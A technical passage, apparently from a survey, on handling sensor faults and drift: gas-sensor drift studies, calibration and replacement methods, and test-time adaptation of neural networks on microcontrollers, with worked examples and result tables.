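Paek and Kong used K-Radar, a dataset recorded in real fog, rain, sleet and snow. They trained their model on all seven combinations of camera, LiDAR and radar, and report a 20.1% improvement in three-dimensional detection over earlier fusion methods. But bad weather mostly exposes the limitations of undamaged sensors, so a good result in snow doesn't guarantee that the model will handle a cracked lens or a failing laser.

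### Do more sensors cause more conflicts?

Each additional sensor can contradict the others, which is one argument for using fewer, as Tesla did when it removed radar. The Zoox results support this argument. Delayed camera images ruined pedestrian detection, and the model detected pedestrians slightly better with no camera images than with images that arrived on time.

Disagreement between sensors can reveal a fault. In the distance example, the difference between the readings of two working sensors would have a standard deviation of √(2² + 0.5²), or about 2.1 m, so a gap of 10 m is almost five standard deviations. A system that checks the gap before averaging can detect the fault, and a radar reading of 51 m would also identify the LiDAR as the faulty sensor. A car with only the faulty LiDAR would accept 60 m without warning.

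Extra sensors can raise or lower the risk of a bad result, depending on how one silent fault affects the output. Suppose each sensor independently has a 1% chance of a silent fault on a given trip. If one faulty sensor is enough to spoil the result, going from one sensor to three raises the risk from 1% to about 3%. If the three-sensor system can tolerate any single fault, the risk falls to about 0.03%. The results for delayed images and crosstalk suggest that a detector trained only on intact or missing data can be much more vulnerable to a single silent fault than its scores for missing sensors imply.

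## Sensor drift, recalibration and replacement

The faults in the driving tests last seconds or minutes, and software can simulate them. Drift takes months or years, so realistic data on it take just as long to collect. Gas sensors, for example, drift strongly, and researchers have repeatedly exposed the same sensors to the same gases for up to three years.

### How gas sensors age

A metal-oxide gas sensor contains a heated film whose electrical resistance changes when gas reacts with its surface. Each sensor responds to many gases, so an "electronic nose" combines several types of sensor and uses a classifier to identify the gas from the pattern of their responses.

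*Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) attributes drift mostly to ageing and poisoning. A sensor ages as the surface of its film reorganises over time. Poisoning happens when gases from earlier measurements, or other contaminants, bind to the surface and come off slowly or not at all. Both cause a measurement shift, because the sensor's response changes while the gas stays the same. Poisoning also depends on past exposure, so two sensors of the same type can drift differently. In the wind-tunnel recordings Dennler and colleagues analysed, the sensors nearest the centre of the gas stream drifted most.

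*Not all those who drift are lost* (Hurst, Kalinichev and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes in the sensor itself, such as aging, from environmental drift, as when a rise in temperature alters a humidity sensor's reading. A thermometer beside the humidity sensor can help correct that error, but it doesn't measure how much the humidity sensor has aged.

### Three years of measurements in San Diego

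Vergara and colleagues at the University of California San Diego exposed 16 metal-oxide sensors to six gases over 36 months and published the 13,910 measurements in 2012. The gases were ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol and toluene, at 5 to 1,000 parts per million. Eight features describe each sensor's response, for a total of 128 per measurement. The data are divided into ten chronological batches, and the team deliberately left a five-month gap to let contamination build up.

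In *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift*, Zheng and Paiva (2021) trained a logistic regression classifier on the 445 measurements from the first two months. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 in that batch. With the same scaling, values in the next batch ranged from −57.8 to 2,624, and the classifier's accuracy fell considerably over the following months.

Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, trained a small neural network on data from the first ten months and used months 11 to 16 to choose its settings. In months 17 to 36, the network correctly identified 57.6% of each gas's measurements, on average across the gases. Guessing would give 20% because the test covered five gases. It left out toluene, which is missing from several of the middle batches.

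Cross-validation, the usual way of testing a classifier, hides this loss because it mixes measurements from all periods, so the classifier is never tested on drift beyond what was in its training data. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (Schaller, Kruse and colleagues, 2025) first used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. A random forest reached an F1 score of 0.98. When it was trained on months 1 to 16 and tested on months 17 to 36, it scored 0.56.

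### Correcting the readings

The cheapest remedy is baseline subtraction. The device measures clean air first and then uses the difference between the response to the gas and this baseline, or the ratio of the two. Suppose a sensor's signal is 10 units in clean air and 25 in ethanol:

| Change in the sensor | Clean air | Ethanol | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 25 | 15 | 2.5 |
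| The whole signal rises by 3 | 13 | 28 | 15 | 2.2 |
| The whole signal grows by 20% | 12 | 30 | 18 | 2.5 |
| The response to ethanol halves | 10 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 1.75 |

The difference corrects an offset and the ratio corrects a gain, but neither corrects a loss of sensitivity to the gas. The San Diego features already include such a difference and ratio, but the classifiers still lost accuracy.

To measure the loss of sensitivity, a technician or an automatic valve regularly exposes the sensor to a known concentration of a reference gas. If the response was 15 units at installation and is now 7.5, the software doubles later responses. However, Schaller and colleagues point out that responses to different gases may drift at different rates. If the response to ethanol halves while the response to ammonia falls by a tenth, a correction based on ethanol alone would make the ammonia readings 80%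 too high. The device then needs a reference for each gas, which adds to the cost of every calibration.

Zheng and Paiva tried subtracting each batch's average from its features, a correction that needs no reference gas or new labels. This kept accuracy at 70–75% until about month 20, but accuracy was much worse in the last batches. The correction assumes that every batch contains the same mix of gases. If a batch contains more ammonia, its average changes even though the sensor has not, just as a larger share of worn bearings raised the mean reading on the pump. Subtracting that average then makes correct readings wrong. The San Diego batches differ in their mix of gases, and Landers notes that the concentrations vary too.

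### Updating the classifier

Recalibration corrects the readings for every program that uses them, while retraining adapts one classifier to the uncorrected readings. Retraining therefore helps when nobody can restore the original signal.

One approach is to train an ensemble of classifiers, each on a successive period of a few months, and combine their votes. Giving more weight to the classifiers that do best on the latest labelled data helps the ensemble follow the drift, but each new classifier needs its own labelled data. Schaller and colleagues tested an ensemble with equal votes and no labels after month 16, which is a harsh test of a method that relies on fresh labels, and its F1 score fell to 0.29.

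Labelling only a few new measurements takes less work. In active learning, the software selects the measurements likely to be most informative, often those with the least certain predictions. A person identifies the gas in each, and the engineer retrains the classifier. A logistic regression with 128 features and six gases has 774 weights, far too many to learn from 30 labels alone, so the engineer adds the new examples to the old ones or adjusts only a few of the weights. Even a small set takes time to collect. In the wind tunnel, each recording lasted 260 seconds, so 100 recordings would take more than seven hours, not counting the ventilation between them.

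It is unclear how much a few labels would help on the San Diego data. Schaller and colleagues retrained their models after each new labelled batch, but the batches contain 161 to 3,613 measurements, more than a technician could label on a short visit.

Training can also make a classifier less sensitive to drift before it occurs. Landers estimated how the sensors had drifted during the first 16 months, after removing the effects of gas and concentration, and summarised the drift as four directions in the 128-dimensional data. Landers then trained the network with a penalty on output changes along those directions. This raised average accuracy in months 17 to 36 from 57.6% to 68.0%. Penalising changes along four random directions gave 57.4%, so the gain came from using the estimated drift and not from smoothing in general.

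Schaller and colleagues used AutoML, software that automatically searches for a good combination of models, settings and preprocessing. It settled on an ensemble of eight models, five of them random forests, and reached an F1 score of 0.76. Without the search for preprocessing steps, the score was 0.61. The table compares the costs and results, all of them on real drift:

| Approach | Labelled measurements | Result in later months |
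|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, each batch centred on its average | 445 from months 1–2 | 70–75% correct until about month 20, then much worse |
| Neural network, ordinary training | 3,554 from months 1–16 | 57.6% correct |
| Neural network, less sensitive to earlier drift | 3,554 from months 1–16 | 68.0% correct |
| Ensemble with equal votes | 3,633 from months 1–16 | F1 0.29 |
| Convolutional neural network | 3,633 from months 1–16 | F1 0.60 |
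| AutoML | 3,633 from months 1–16 | F1 0.76 |

Only rows from the same study are directly comparable, because the tests used different months, gases and scores. Within each study, the better method needed no extra labels, so the gains required only more computation during development. Even with these gains, the classifiers were far less accurate than on fresh sensors; AutoML scored 0.99 in cross-validation.

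*Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (Dong, Li and Yajima, August 2026) describes a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in brief pulses, that adapts without new labels. For each new measurement, the network takes the output unit with the highest score as its answer and strengthens the connections that led to that answer. It processes one sample at a time and stores none, which would suit a small device, but the researchers have so far run it only in simulation.

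Their main tests used four types of simulated drift: gradual drift, random drift, failing sensors and abrupt changes. The network learned from labelled data for the first ten of 50 stages and adapted by itself for the other 40. It was more accurate than versions without the spiking front end or without continuous learning. They also compared it with older methods on the San Diego data, but reported only each method's accuracy on its best gas. A method's accuracy on one gas is weak evidence of its accuracy on the others, since a classifier that always answers "ethanol" would identify every ethanol sample. One of Landers's networks averaged 66% over five gases but identified only 7.3% of the acetaldehyde measurements.

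Retraining a classifier on its own predictions can also make it worse. Zheng and Paiva did this repeatedly, using only predictions with at least 99% confidence, and the retrained classifier did worse than the one they had left unchanged.

### A benchmark in which drift revealed the gas

In 2013 Vergara and colleagues published a different dataset, recorded in a wind tunnel over 16 months. It contains 18,000 recordings of ten gases from 72 metal-oxide sensors. The two datasets are easy to confuse, and Schaller and colleagues cite Dennler and colleagues' analysis of the wind-tunnel data as if it described the three-year San Diego data.

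Dennler and colleagues used file names to determine when each wind-tunnel recording was made, and found that the experimenters had measured the gases in separate blocks, often weeks apart. The original paper mentions a "random order", which readers could take to include the order of the gases.

The sensors' baselines drifted, so a classifier could use the baseline to infer roughly when a recording was made, and the date to infer which gas was used. To test how much this mattered, Dennler and colleagues trained a classifier on only the first tenth of a second of each recording, before the gas entered the tunnel at 20 seconds. The classifier still identified the gas in 94.3% of cases, compared with about 10% for guessing.

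Subtracting the baseline reduced the problem but did not remove it. Accuracy was at chance at the start of a recording but clearly above chance after five seconds, before any gas was released. The signal also drifted slightly within each recording, and the pattern of this drift changed over the months.

To minimize drift in the data, the researchers then kept only three gases measured at around the same time, chose a less affected sensor board and left out the sensor type that drifted most. Without baseline subtraction, accuracy was about 75% before the gas reached the sensors and hardly improved afterwards. With baseline subtraction, accuracy began near the chance level of 33% and rose to slightly above 60% once the gas arrived.

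That is far below the near-perfect scores on the full dataset, although three gases should be easier to tell apart than ten. The difference may be partly because the chosen board was to one side of the gas stream and probably received less gas. Dennler and colleagues conclude that at least 17 publications that compared gas classifiers on the dataset probably reported inflated scores. They also warn that researchers may have discarded good methods that looked poor by comparison. Studies that used the data to estimate the distance to a gas source are not affected, because they do not try to identify the gas.

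Randomising the order of the gases prevents the error. Suppose a sensor's baseline rises by 1 unit a day. If an experimenter measures ethanol for the first three days and methanol for the next three, a baseline threshold set between the day-three and day-four values separates the two gases perfectly, even if the sensor responds to neither. If the experimenter picks the gas at random before each recording, both gases have about the same average baseline, so the baseline no longer identifies the gas. The drift still makes the task harder, as it would in practice. Dennler and colleagues also recommend measuring a reference gas at short intervals. Where random order is impractical, they suggest recording each gas in several separate blocks, so that the training and test data can come from different times.

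Readers can check a published drift result by plotting when each class was recorded and looking for classes recorded in blocks. If the data include a period before exposure, a classifier trained on that period alone should do no better than chance. Readers can also test the classifier on recordings made after the training data, provided the later recordings also mix the order of the gases. The same checks apply to other sensors. If a technician records all the undamaged bearings in spring and all the worn ones in autumn, a drifting accelerometer could make a useless classifier look accurate.

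### Replacing a sensor

When a sensor drifts too far or fails, its replacement has its own offset and gain. Regression can match the new sensor's readings to the old one's, but it requires pairs of readings taken from both sensors at the same time. If a pump's thermometer fails in May and a technician fits a new one in June, there are no such pairs.

Shi (2019), in *Learning to Adapt to Sensor Changes and Failures*, describes a method called Adaptation to Sensor Changes (ASC), which uses other sensors as a link. These reference sensors, such as the pump's motor current and the room temperature, record both before and after the replacement. ASC assumes that their readings correlate with those of both the old and the new sensor. It looks for a function f that estimates what the old sensor would have shown, given the reference readings r and the new sensor's reading x_new. To compare a record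 from before the replacement with one from after it, the method calculates

D = ‖r_before − r_after‖² + (x_old − f(r_after, x_new))²

D is small if the reference readings are similar and the estimate is close to the old sensor's reading. The method then works in steps:

1. It starts with a rough guess for f.
2. For each record from before the replacement, it finds the most similar records from after it, and vice versa.
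3. It adjusts f to reduce the total of D over these matches.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until f settles, usually within 50 rounds.

The new sensor may even measure a different quantity from the old one. For example, a dew-point sensor can replace a broken humidity sensor if the system also has a thermometer. The thermometer alone isn't enough, because at 68 °F the relative humidity is about 53% if the dew point is 50 °F and about 76% if it is 60 °F.

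Shi tested ASC on 30 weather stations. To imitate a replacement, the test took one sensor away from a station at the end of 2016 and used all six sensors of a nearby station as the new sensors in 2017. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in reconstructing the first station's readings:

| Sensor | Most similar new sensor used directly | Reference sensors only | ASC |
|---|---|---|---|
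| Temperature (°F) | 3.94 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Humidity (%) | 5.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dew point (°F) | 3.89 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Wind speed (mph) | 8.24 | 5.20 | 5.11 |
| Wind gust (mph) | 10.81 | 6.65 | 6.31 |
| Pressure (Pa) | 7.82 | 3.42 | 1.83 |

Most of the correction came from the reference sensors. This is unsurprising for temperature, humidity and dew point, because any two largely determine the third, and the station still had the other two. ASC reduced the error by an average of 6.4% compared with the best alternative, but by only 2.4% when pressure is left out of the average.

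In a separate test, Shi simulated replacing a sensor by substituting one of the same type from a nearby station, and gave ASC only one month of the new sensor's data. An adaptation counted as successful if its error was smaller than the usual difference between neighbouring stations. The success rate was 95.4% for temperature but only 66.7% for wind gusts. Neither test involved an actual replacement, and two stations differ in their weather as well as in their sensors.

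The method also requires the relationship between the reference sensors and the measured quantity to stay the same. Suppose a technician replaces the pump's worn bearing and its thermometer on the same visit. The new bearing runs cooler at the same motor current, but ASC would raise the lower readings as if the new thermometer were at fault. If the old sensor still works, it is safer to run both sensors side by side for a few days and compare them directly with ordinary regression.

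### Identical devices that respond differently

A manufacturer would like to train a model once and install it on every device. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Ready for E-Nose Data?*, Choi and Kamruzzaman (2026) tested this approach on recordings from five electronic noses of the same design, each with eight metal-oxide sensors. They trained models to distinguish four gases using data from all but one nose, then tested them on the nose left out. One nose had faulty data, so they never used it for testing. They compared a small neural network with Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecasting model that they trained further on the gas data.

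| Nose left out | Small network | Chronos-2 | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.6% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| 2 | 92.3% | 81.3% | 85.4% |
| 3 | 51.7% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| 4 | 25.8% | 75.0% | 87.5% |

The small network did well on two of the noses but no better than guessing on the fourth. A developer who had tested it only on those two would have had no warning of this failure. Combining the models gave much more even results but required running both. Even the small network has about three million weights, which take up 3 megabytes as 8-bit integers, far more than a typical microcontroller's working memory.

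The experimenters also tested the noses on different days, so the results do not show how much of the difference came from the hardware rather than from drift or conditions on the day. A manufacturer can avoid this by testing several devices together. Measuring a reference gas with each device before delivery would reveal a unit as unusual as the fourth nose.

### When to recalibrate

Hurst and colleagues call calibration the only cure for drift and use correction to make it less frequent. They studied sensors for dissolved oxygen in water, whose signal x depends on the oxygen level y as

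x = β₀ + β₁·y

β₀ is the baseline and β₁ the sensitivity, and measuring two known oxygen levels is enough to calculate both. Between calibrations, most devices keep using the last values. Hurst and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve through the past values of each coefficient, with more weight on the more precise calibrations, and use the curve to estimate the current value.

Suppose the baseline stays at 5 mV, while the sensitivity falls from 0.50 mV per percentage point on day 0 to 0.45 on day 10. If it keeps falling at the same rate, it will be 0.425 on day 15. A signal of 39 mV will then mean (39 − 5)/0.425 = 80% oxygen saturation, but a device still using the sensitivity from day 10 would show 76%.

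This method reduced the mean squared error by more than 20% on average and by up to 90%. A 20% reduction in squared error lowers the typical error by about 11%. With 20 past calibrations, the method's main table has 400 numbers, or 1.6 kilobytes at four bytes each, which a microcontroller can store.

Whether correction is worthwhile depends mainly on how predictable the drift is. If a sensor drifts steadily by 2 °C a year and a technician recalibrates it every six months, the error reaches 1 °C just before each visit. Software that estimates the drift rate to within 20% would keep the error below 0.2 °C with the same visits, or below 1 °C with a visit every two and a half years. If each month's drift is random and independent of the last, past calibrations do not help to predict it, and more frequent recalibration is the only way to reduce the error. The typical error then grows with the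 square root of the time since the last calibration, so halving it takes four times as many visits.

A schedule can also account for differences between sensors. Hurst and colleagues calibrate the sensors with the most uncertain estimates more often and the others less often, while keeping the total number of calibrations the same. For example, suppose two sensors are each calibrated every 50 hours, neither may go longer than 100 hours without calibration, and one sensor's estimate is three times as uncertain as the other's. Their formula moves the intervals towards 40 hours for the more uncertain sensor and about 67 hours for the other. This adjustment reduced the mean squared error by up to a further 15.7%.

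Scheduled recalibration is therefore the better choice when visits are cheap, drift is erratic or an undetected error could cause harm. Continuous correction is more useful when a sensor is hard to reach and drifts smoothly. Neither method protects against a sudden poisoning the day after a calibration, because Hurst and colleagues' curve assumes gradual change and a fixed schedule leaves the error in place until the next visit. The device still needs to compare the sensor's readings with those of other sensors to detect the error.

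## Adapting the model on the device without labels

Test-time adaptation changes a deployed model using only the unlabelled data it receives in use. It suits devices such as a camera on a lamp post, which may go for years without a technician recalibrating its drifting sensor against a known reference or an engineer retraining its classifier with new labels. Much of the research on test-time adaptation concerns batch normalization layers in neural networks.

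### Three ways to adapt

A convolutional network turns a picture into channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern, such as a vertical edge, appears in each part of the picture. Batch normalization rescales every channel so that the next layer receives values in the range it was trained on:

BN(u) = γ · (u − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here u is a value in the channel, μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the offset β during training. A deployed network normally uses a fixed μ and σ² from the training data, so on data like the training data, each channel's output has mean β and standard deviation |γ|.

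The simplest way to adapt is to refresh μ and σ² using recent inputs. If a fault turns every u into a·u + d, with a positive a, the mean and standard deviation change accordingly, and the refreshed formula gives the same output as before the fault. The method therefore assumes that the fault acts on each channel as a gain and an offset, and that the recent inputs contain the usual mix of classes. Refreshing can work with little data. On the tumour images from other hospitals, Eastwood and colleagues reached 82.6% with five images per class, close to the 84% they reached with all the images. On the most severe corruption of their handwritten characters, however, refreshing made no difference.

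TENT, short for test entropy minimization, also refreshes μ and σ², but then adjusts γ and β to lower the entropy of the predictions:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i. With two classes, a prediction of 60% to 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 95% to 5% has an entropy of 0.20. TENT calculates the gradient of H, which is how much H would change with a small change in each γ and β. It then adjusts γ and β a step in the direction that lowers H. Each step makes the network more confident in the answers it already gives, so TENT relies on most of those answers still being right.

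Eastwood and colleagues' own method, feature restoration, uses more information about the training data. Before deployment, it stores a histogram of each feature that the network passes to its final classifying layer, and of each class score. After a fault, it adjusts the earlier layers until the histograms from new data match the stored ones. For a feature with a share p_b of its training values in bin b and a share q_b of its new values there, the mismatch is

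D = ½ Σ_b (p_b − q_b) ln(p_b / q_b)

The method adapts the earliest layers first, because blur or a change in brightness mainly affects simple patterns such as edges. On the most severe corruption, this order raised accuracy from 15.3% to 84.6%. However, Eastwood and colleagues chose their settings using labelled data from the new conditions, which a deployed device would not have.

| Method | What it changes | What it assumes | Needs gradients |
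|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshing | μ and σ² | The fault is a gain and an offset on each channel, and the mix of classes is as usual. | No |
| TENT | μ, σ², γ and β | The same, and most predictions are still right. | Yes |
| Feature restoration | The layers before the classifier | The fault is reversible, and the mix of classes is as usual. | Yes |

All three also assume that the sensor changed and the world did not. Because of the identification problem, the sensor's data alone cannot confirm this.

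### Why small devices block these methods

Conversion tools for small devices usually remove the normalization layers. A convolution multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Normalization then multiplies the sum by one constant and adds another, so a tool can fold both operations into a single layer with new weights W′ and a new offset b′:

W′ = W · γ / √(σ² + ε)

b′ = β − μ · γ / √(σ² + ε)

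Suppose a channel calculates u = 3x from its input x, and its normalization layer has μ = 6, σ = 2, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.2. The output is 0.5 · (3x − 6)/2 + 0.2 = 0.75x − 1.3. The folded layer stores only 0.75 and −1.3. It gives the same output with less computation, but it no longer contains a mean or variance to update.

*FORGE* (Rehan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that refreshing the normalization statistics of an 8-bit network raised its accuracy on corrupted pictures by 20.1 percentage points while the network still had its normalization layers, but gave no gain after those layers were folded into the weights.

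TENT and feature restoration are also hard to run on microcontrollers because they need gradients, which the usual software for these devices cannot calculate. Calculating gradients requires keeping the layers' outputs in memory and working backwards through the network. Rehan and colleagues cite an engine that trains 8-bit networks within 256 kilobytes, but such engines need far more memory and computation than software that only makes predictions.

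Adjusting fewer parameters saves less time than one might expect. TENT's γ and β make up about 0.02% of the trainable parameters in ResNet18, a common image classifier, but to adjust anything in the first layer, the program has to work back through all the later layers. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdaShadow*, found that updating one early layer took about as long as updating the last four.

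One compromise is to fold only part of the network. In *LeanTTA*, Dong, Kwon and colleagues (2025) kept the normalization layers in the first half of ResNet18 and folded the rest. On a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a small single-board computer, a prediction took 0.118 seconds, compared with 0.065 seconds for the fully folded network. Accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from 75.7% to 78.7%, about the same as when every normalization layer was kept.

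### FORGE, line by line

Rehan and colleagues' method, FORGE, works on a fully folded network. Folding removes μ and σ² but does not change the output, which on training data still has mean β and standard deviation |γ| in each channel. FORGE stores these two numbers per channel as targets. It also keeps a running mean μ̄ and a running variance σ̄², which start at β and γ². For each new picture or batch of pictures, the algorithm has four lines:

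1. Calculate the mean and variance of the channel's values.
2. Move μ̄ and σ̄² a fraction m of the way towards them.
3. Replace each value x with x̂ = |γ| · (x − μ̄) / √(σ̄² + ε) + β.
4. Pass the result to the next layer.

FORGE calculates no gradients and changes no weights. Suppose a channel has a target mean of 0.2 and a target standard deviation of 0.5, and a fault has moved the running mean to 1.1 and the running standard deviation to 0.8. A value of 1.5 is half a running standard deviation above the running mean, since (1.5 − 1.1)/0.8 = 0.5. FORGE moves it to half a target standard deviation above the target mean, which is 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.45.

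If the fault multiplied the channel's values by 1.6 and added 0.78, the correction is exactly right, because 1.6 · 0.45 + 0.78 = 1.5. The same holds for any positive gain and any offset. If random noise caused part of the larger spread, the correction still restores the standard deviation to 0.5, but part of that spread is noise.

The fraction m controls how quickly FORGE responds. Rehan and colleagues set it to the number of pictures in the batch divided by 640, so a device that processes one picture at a time moves its running values by 1/640 of the difference with each picture. After a sudden fault, half the adjustment takes about 440 pictures and 90% takes nearly 1,500. At the speed they measured, about three pictures a second, the device needs more than two minutes to reach half and about seven and a half minutes to reach 90%.

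Processing single pictures also introduces a small error, because the variance within one picture leaves out the differences between the averages of different pictures. With Gaussian noise, this omitted part was about 8% of the total variance, so FORGE stretched the values about 5% too much. A smaller m makes the estimate steadier but cannot restore the omitted part, which is missing from every single-picture variance, although Rehan and colleagues suggest that their choice of m controls the error.

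### Results on corrupted pictures

Rehan and colleagues tested FORGE on CIFAR-10-C, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes with 15 types of simulated corruption, all at the highest severity level, 5. Their 8-bit ResNet-20 network classified about 92% of clean pictures correctly and 50.4% of corrupted ones. FORGE raised accuracy on the corrupted pictures by 20.9 points, to 71.3%. TENT gained 24.9 points, but on a floating-point network that kept its normalization layers and could not be deployed in that form on the microcontroller.

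| Corruption | Unadapted | FORGE | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 25.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Defocus blur | 45.0% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 25.6% | 60.3% | 67.3% |
| Impulse noise | 30.8% | 54.3% | 61.1% |
| Brightness | 86.8% | 85.7% | 87.1% |
| JPEG compression | 69.0% | 67.2% | 71.3% |

The unadapted figures in the table are for the floating-point network, whose average was almost the same as that of the 8-bit network. The results fit the distinction between reversible and irreversible faults. Low contrast is mostly a change in gain, which is reversible, and FORGE recovered most of the lost accuracy. Noise destroys information, and accuracy on noisy pictures stayed about 30 points or more below accuracy on clean ones. Adaptation slightly reduced accuracy under brightness changes and JPEG compression.

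Correcting every layer is unnecessary. In a separate test, the researchers ranked the 21 layers by importance on some corruptions and measured accuracy on others. Correcting the top three gave 93% of the gain from correcting all 21. Correcting eight gave the largest gain, 19.6 points compared with 18.4 for all 21, because correcting the less important layers slightly reduced accuracy.

In measurements on an ESP32-S3, an inexpensive microcontroller, FORGE added 21.9 milliseconds to the network's prediction time of 286 milliseconds. It added 8.3 millijoules, or 6.8%, to the energy use of 121.7 millijoules. For all 21 layers, it needs about 6 kilobytes of working memory and 6 kilobytes of permanent storage. The correction uses floating-point arithmetic, so the program has to convert each layer's 8-bit output to floating point and back. The program's floating-point buffers take up 192 kilobytes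 with or without adaptation, for images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

The accuracy figures come from batches of 64 pictures in random order, which is very different from how a camera supplies them. With single pictures, the gain collapsed when m stayed fixed but held up when m shrank with the batch size. The corruption was also present in every picture and never changed in type or strength.

CIFAR-10-C also leaves out many sensor faults, including frozen frames, late frames, swapped colours and sideways pictures. Its impulse noise falls on different pixels in each picture, whereas dead pixels stay in the same place. None of its corruptions imitates a crack or a patch of mud that covers the same part of every picture.

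Mud on the lens could make FORGE harmful because the method uses one mean and one variance for the whole channel. Suppose mud covers a quarter of the lens and produces a constant value of 3 there, while the rest of the channel keeps its normal mean of 0.2 and standard deviation of 0.5. The overall mean rises to 0.9 and the standard deviation to about 1.3. FORGE then shrinks the differences in the clean three-quarters of the picture to about 40% of their proper size.

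The tests also provide little evidence about other types of sensor. A gain fault in an accelerometer resembles low contrast, but a network may need the differences in scale that FORGE removes to distinguish strong vibration from weak.

### Memory and time on real devices

*BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025) tested five adaptation methods under conditions closer to everyday use. The device collects some pictures, adapts the model once, as a phone might while charging, and then uses the adapted model without further changes. On pictures with Gaussian noise, an unadapted network scored 26.9%. TENT did not improve this score with 512 pictures or fewer, and raised it to only 46.2% with 8,192.

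SHOT was the most accurate method in most tests. It makes the network's predictions more confident while keeping them spread over the classes, and trains the network on labels that it guesses by grouping similar pictures. It scored 37.1% after adapting to 128 pictures and about 74% after 8,192. Even 128 of these tiny pictures take up 384 kilobytes, which is more than a microcontroller with 256 kilobytes of working memory can hold. FORGE avoids this problem by storing running averages instead of pictures.

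When the collected pictures had different corruptions, none of the methods reliably improved accuracy, and SHOT often made it worse. A correction for fog is wrong for a noisy picture, and an average of the two may suit neither. SHOT's accuracy fell from 79.9% with one corruption to 39.1% with three on the same picture. These results matter for outdoor cameras, where dirt, rain and poor light often occur together.

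SHOT raised peak memory use by only 8% on a Raspberry Pi 4B. Dong and colleagues found a much larger increase for TENT, from 44.7 to 101.1 megabytes with batches of 64. The studies used different methods and networks, and may have counted memory differently. Smaller batches save memory but can make the adapted network less accurate than the unadapted one. With one image at a time, TENT needed only 48 megabytes, but its accuracy fell to 9.8%, about the same as guessing, compared with 76.3% for the unadapted network.

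Gradient-based adaptation also slows prediction. In Fang and colleagues' tests, TENT raised the time per prediction from 9.8 to 25.8 milliseconds. A camera running at 60 frames a second delivers a frame every 16.6 milliseconds, so the network would keep up only without TENT.

Most studies let each method take as long as it needs. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) compared nine methods with and without time limits. The tests ran on a fast graphics card and used ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted photographs in 1,000 classes. In one test, a new batch arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, just enough time for an unadapted network to process it. If the program was still busy, it skipped batches, and every skipped picture counted as wrong.

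| Method | Accuracy without a time limit | Share of batches processed | Correct answers with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2% | 100% | 18.2% |
| Refreshing | 31.7% | 97.2% | 30.8% |
| TENT | 42.9% | 41.2% | 16.6% |
| CMF | 49.1% | 25.1% | 11.5% |

CMF was the most accurate method without a time limit, but with the limit applied it gave fewer correct answers than the unadapted network because it processed only a quarter of the batches. Across 240 combinations of corruption and time limit, it ranked first in 29 and did worse than no adaptation in 79. When batches arrived a quarter as often, the ranking of methods was almost the same as without a limit. Processing time is therefore not a problem for an instrument that takes one reading a minute, but energy use may be. The ranking also changed with the hardware, and the gradient-based methods did worse on a Raspberry Pi 5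 than on the graphics card.

### When adaptation makes a model worse

Adaptation can make a model worse even without a time limit. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that an adapted model's prediction for one input depends on the other inputs in the batch. In ordinary use, those inputs tend to be alike. For example, a camera on a motorway records mostly cars, and a wristband records hours of sleep.

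In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by testing each method on pictures in random order and on streams in which a few classes dominated at a time. They also used real sequences of accelerometer readings from people's daily lives and of driving videos with simulated rain. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

| Data | Unadapted | Refreshing | TENT | NOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
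| CIFAR-10-C, random order | 42.3% | 21.6% | 18.8% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-10-C, a few classes at a time | 42.3% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 21.1% |
| Driving in simulated rain | 12.3% | 35.4% | 39.6% | 10.9% |
| Accelerometers | 62.6% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 51.0% |

Refreshing and TENT halved the error on pictures in random order but increased it on every realistic stream. A method that refreshes with a running average, as FORGE does, had an error of 63.6% when a few classes dominated, still far worse than no adaptation. FORGE may average over a longer period, but Rehan and colleagues tested it only on inputs in random order.

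The bearing monitor described earlier, with its alarm threshold of 2 °C, shows why this happens. Its training readings, which come from both sound and worn bearings, have a mean of 2 °C and a standard deviation of 2.24 °C. Suppose an engineer adds a step that rescales recent readings to match that mean and standard deviation. On a pump with a sound bearing, the step raises the average reading from 0 °C to 2 °C, so half the readings exceed the threshold. If the bearing wears out, its readings rise and trigger the alarm at first, but the rescaling soon brings their average back to 2 °C, and half of them fall below the threshold. The error rate is 50% in both cases, even though the thermometer is working correctly.

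FORGE can remove a real change in the same way. If a worn bearing rather than a fault had raised the channel's mean from 0.2 to 1.1, the value of 1.5 would still become 0.45, and the evidence of wear would disappear. Slower adaptation leaves more time for an alarm to sound before this happens, but a bearing that wears over months may never trigger the alarm.

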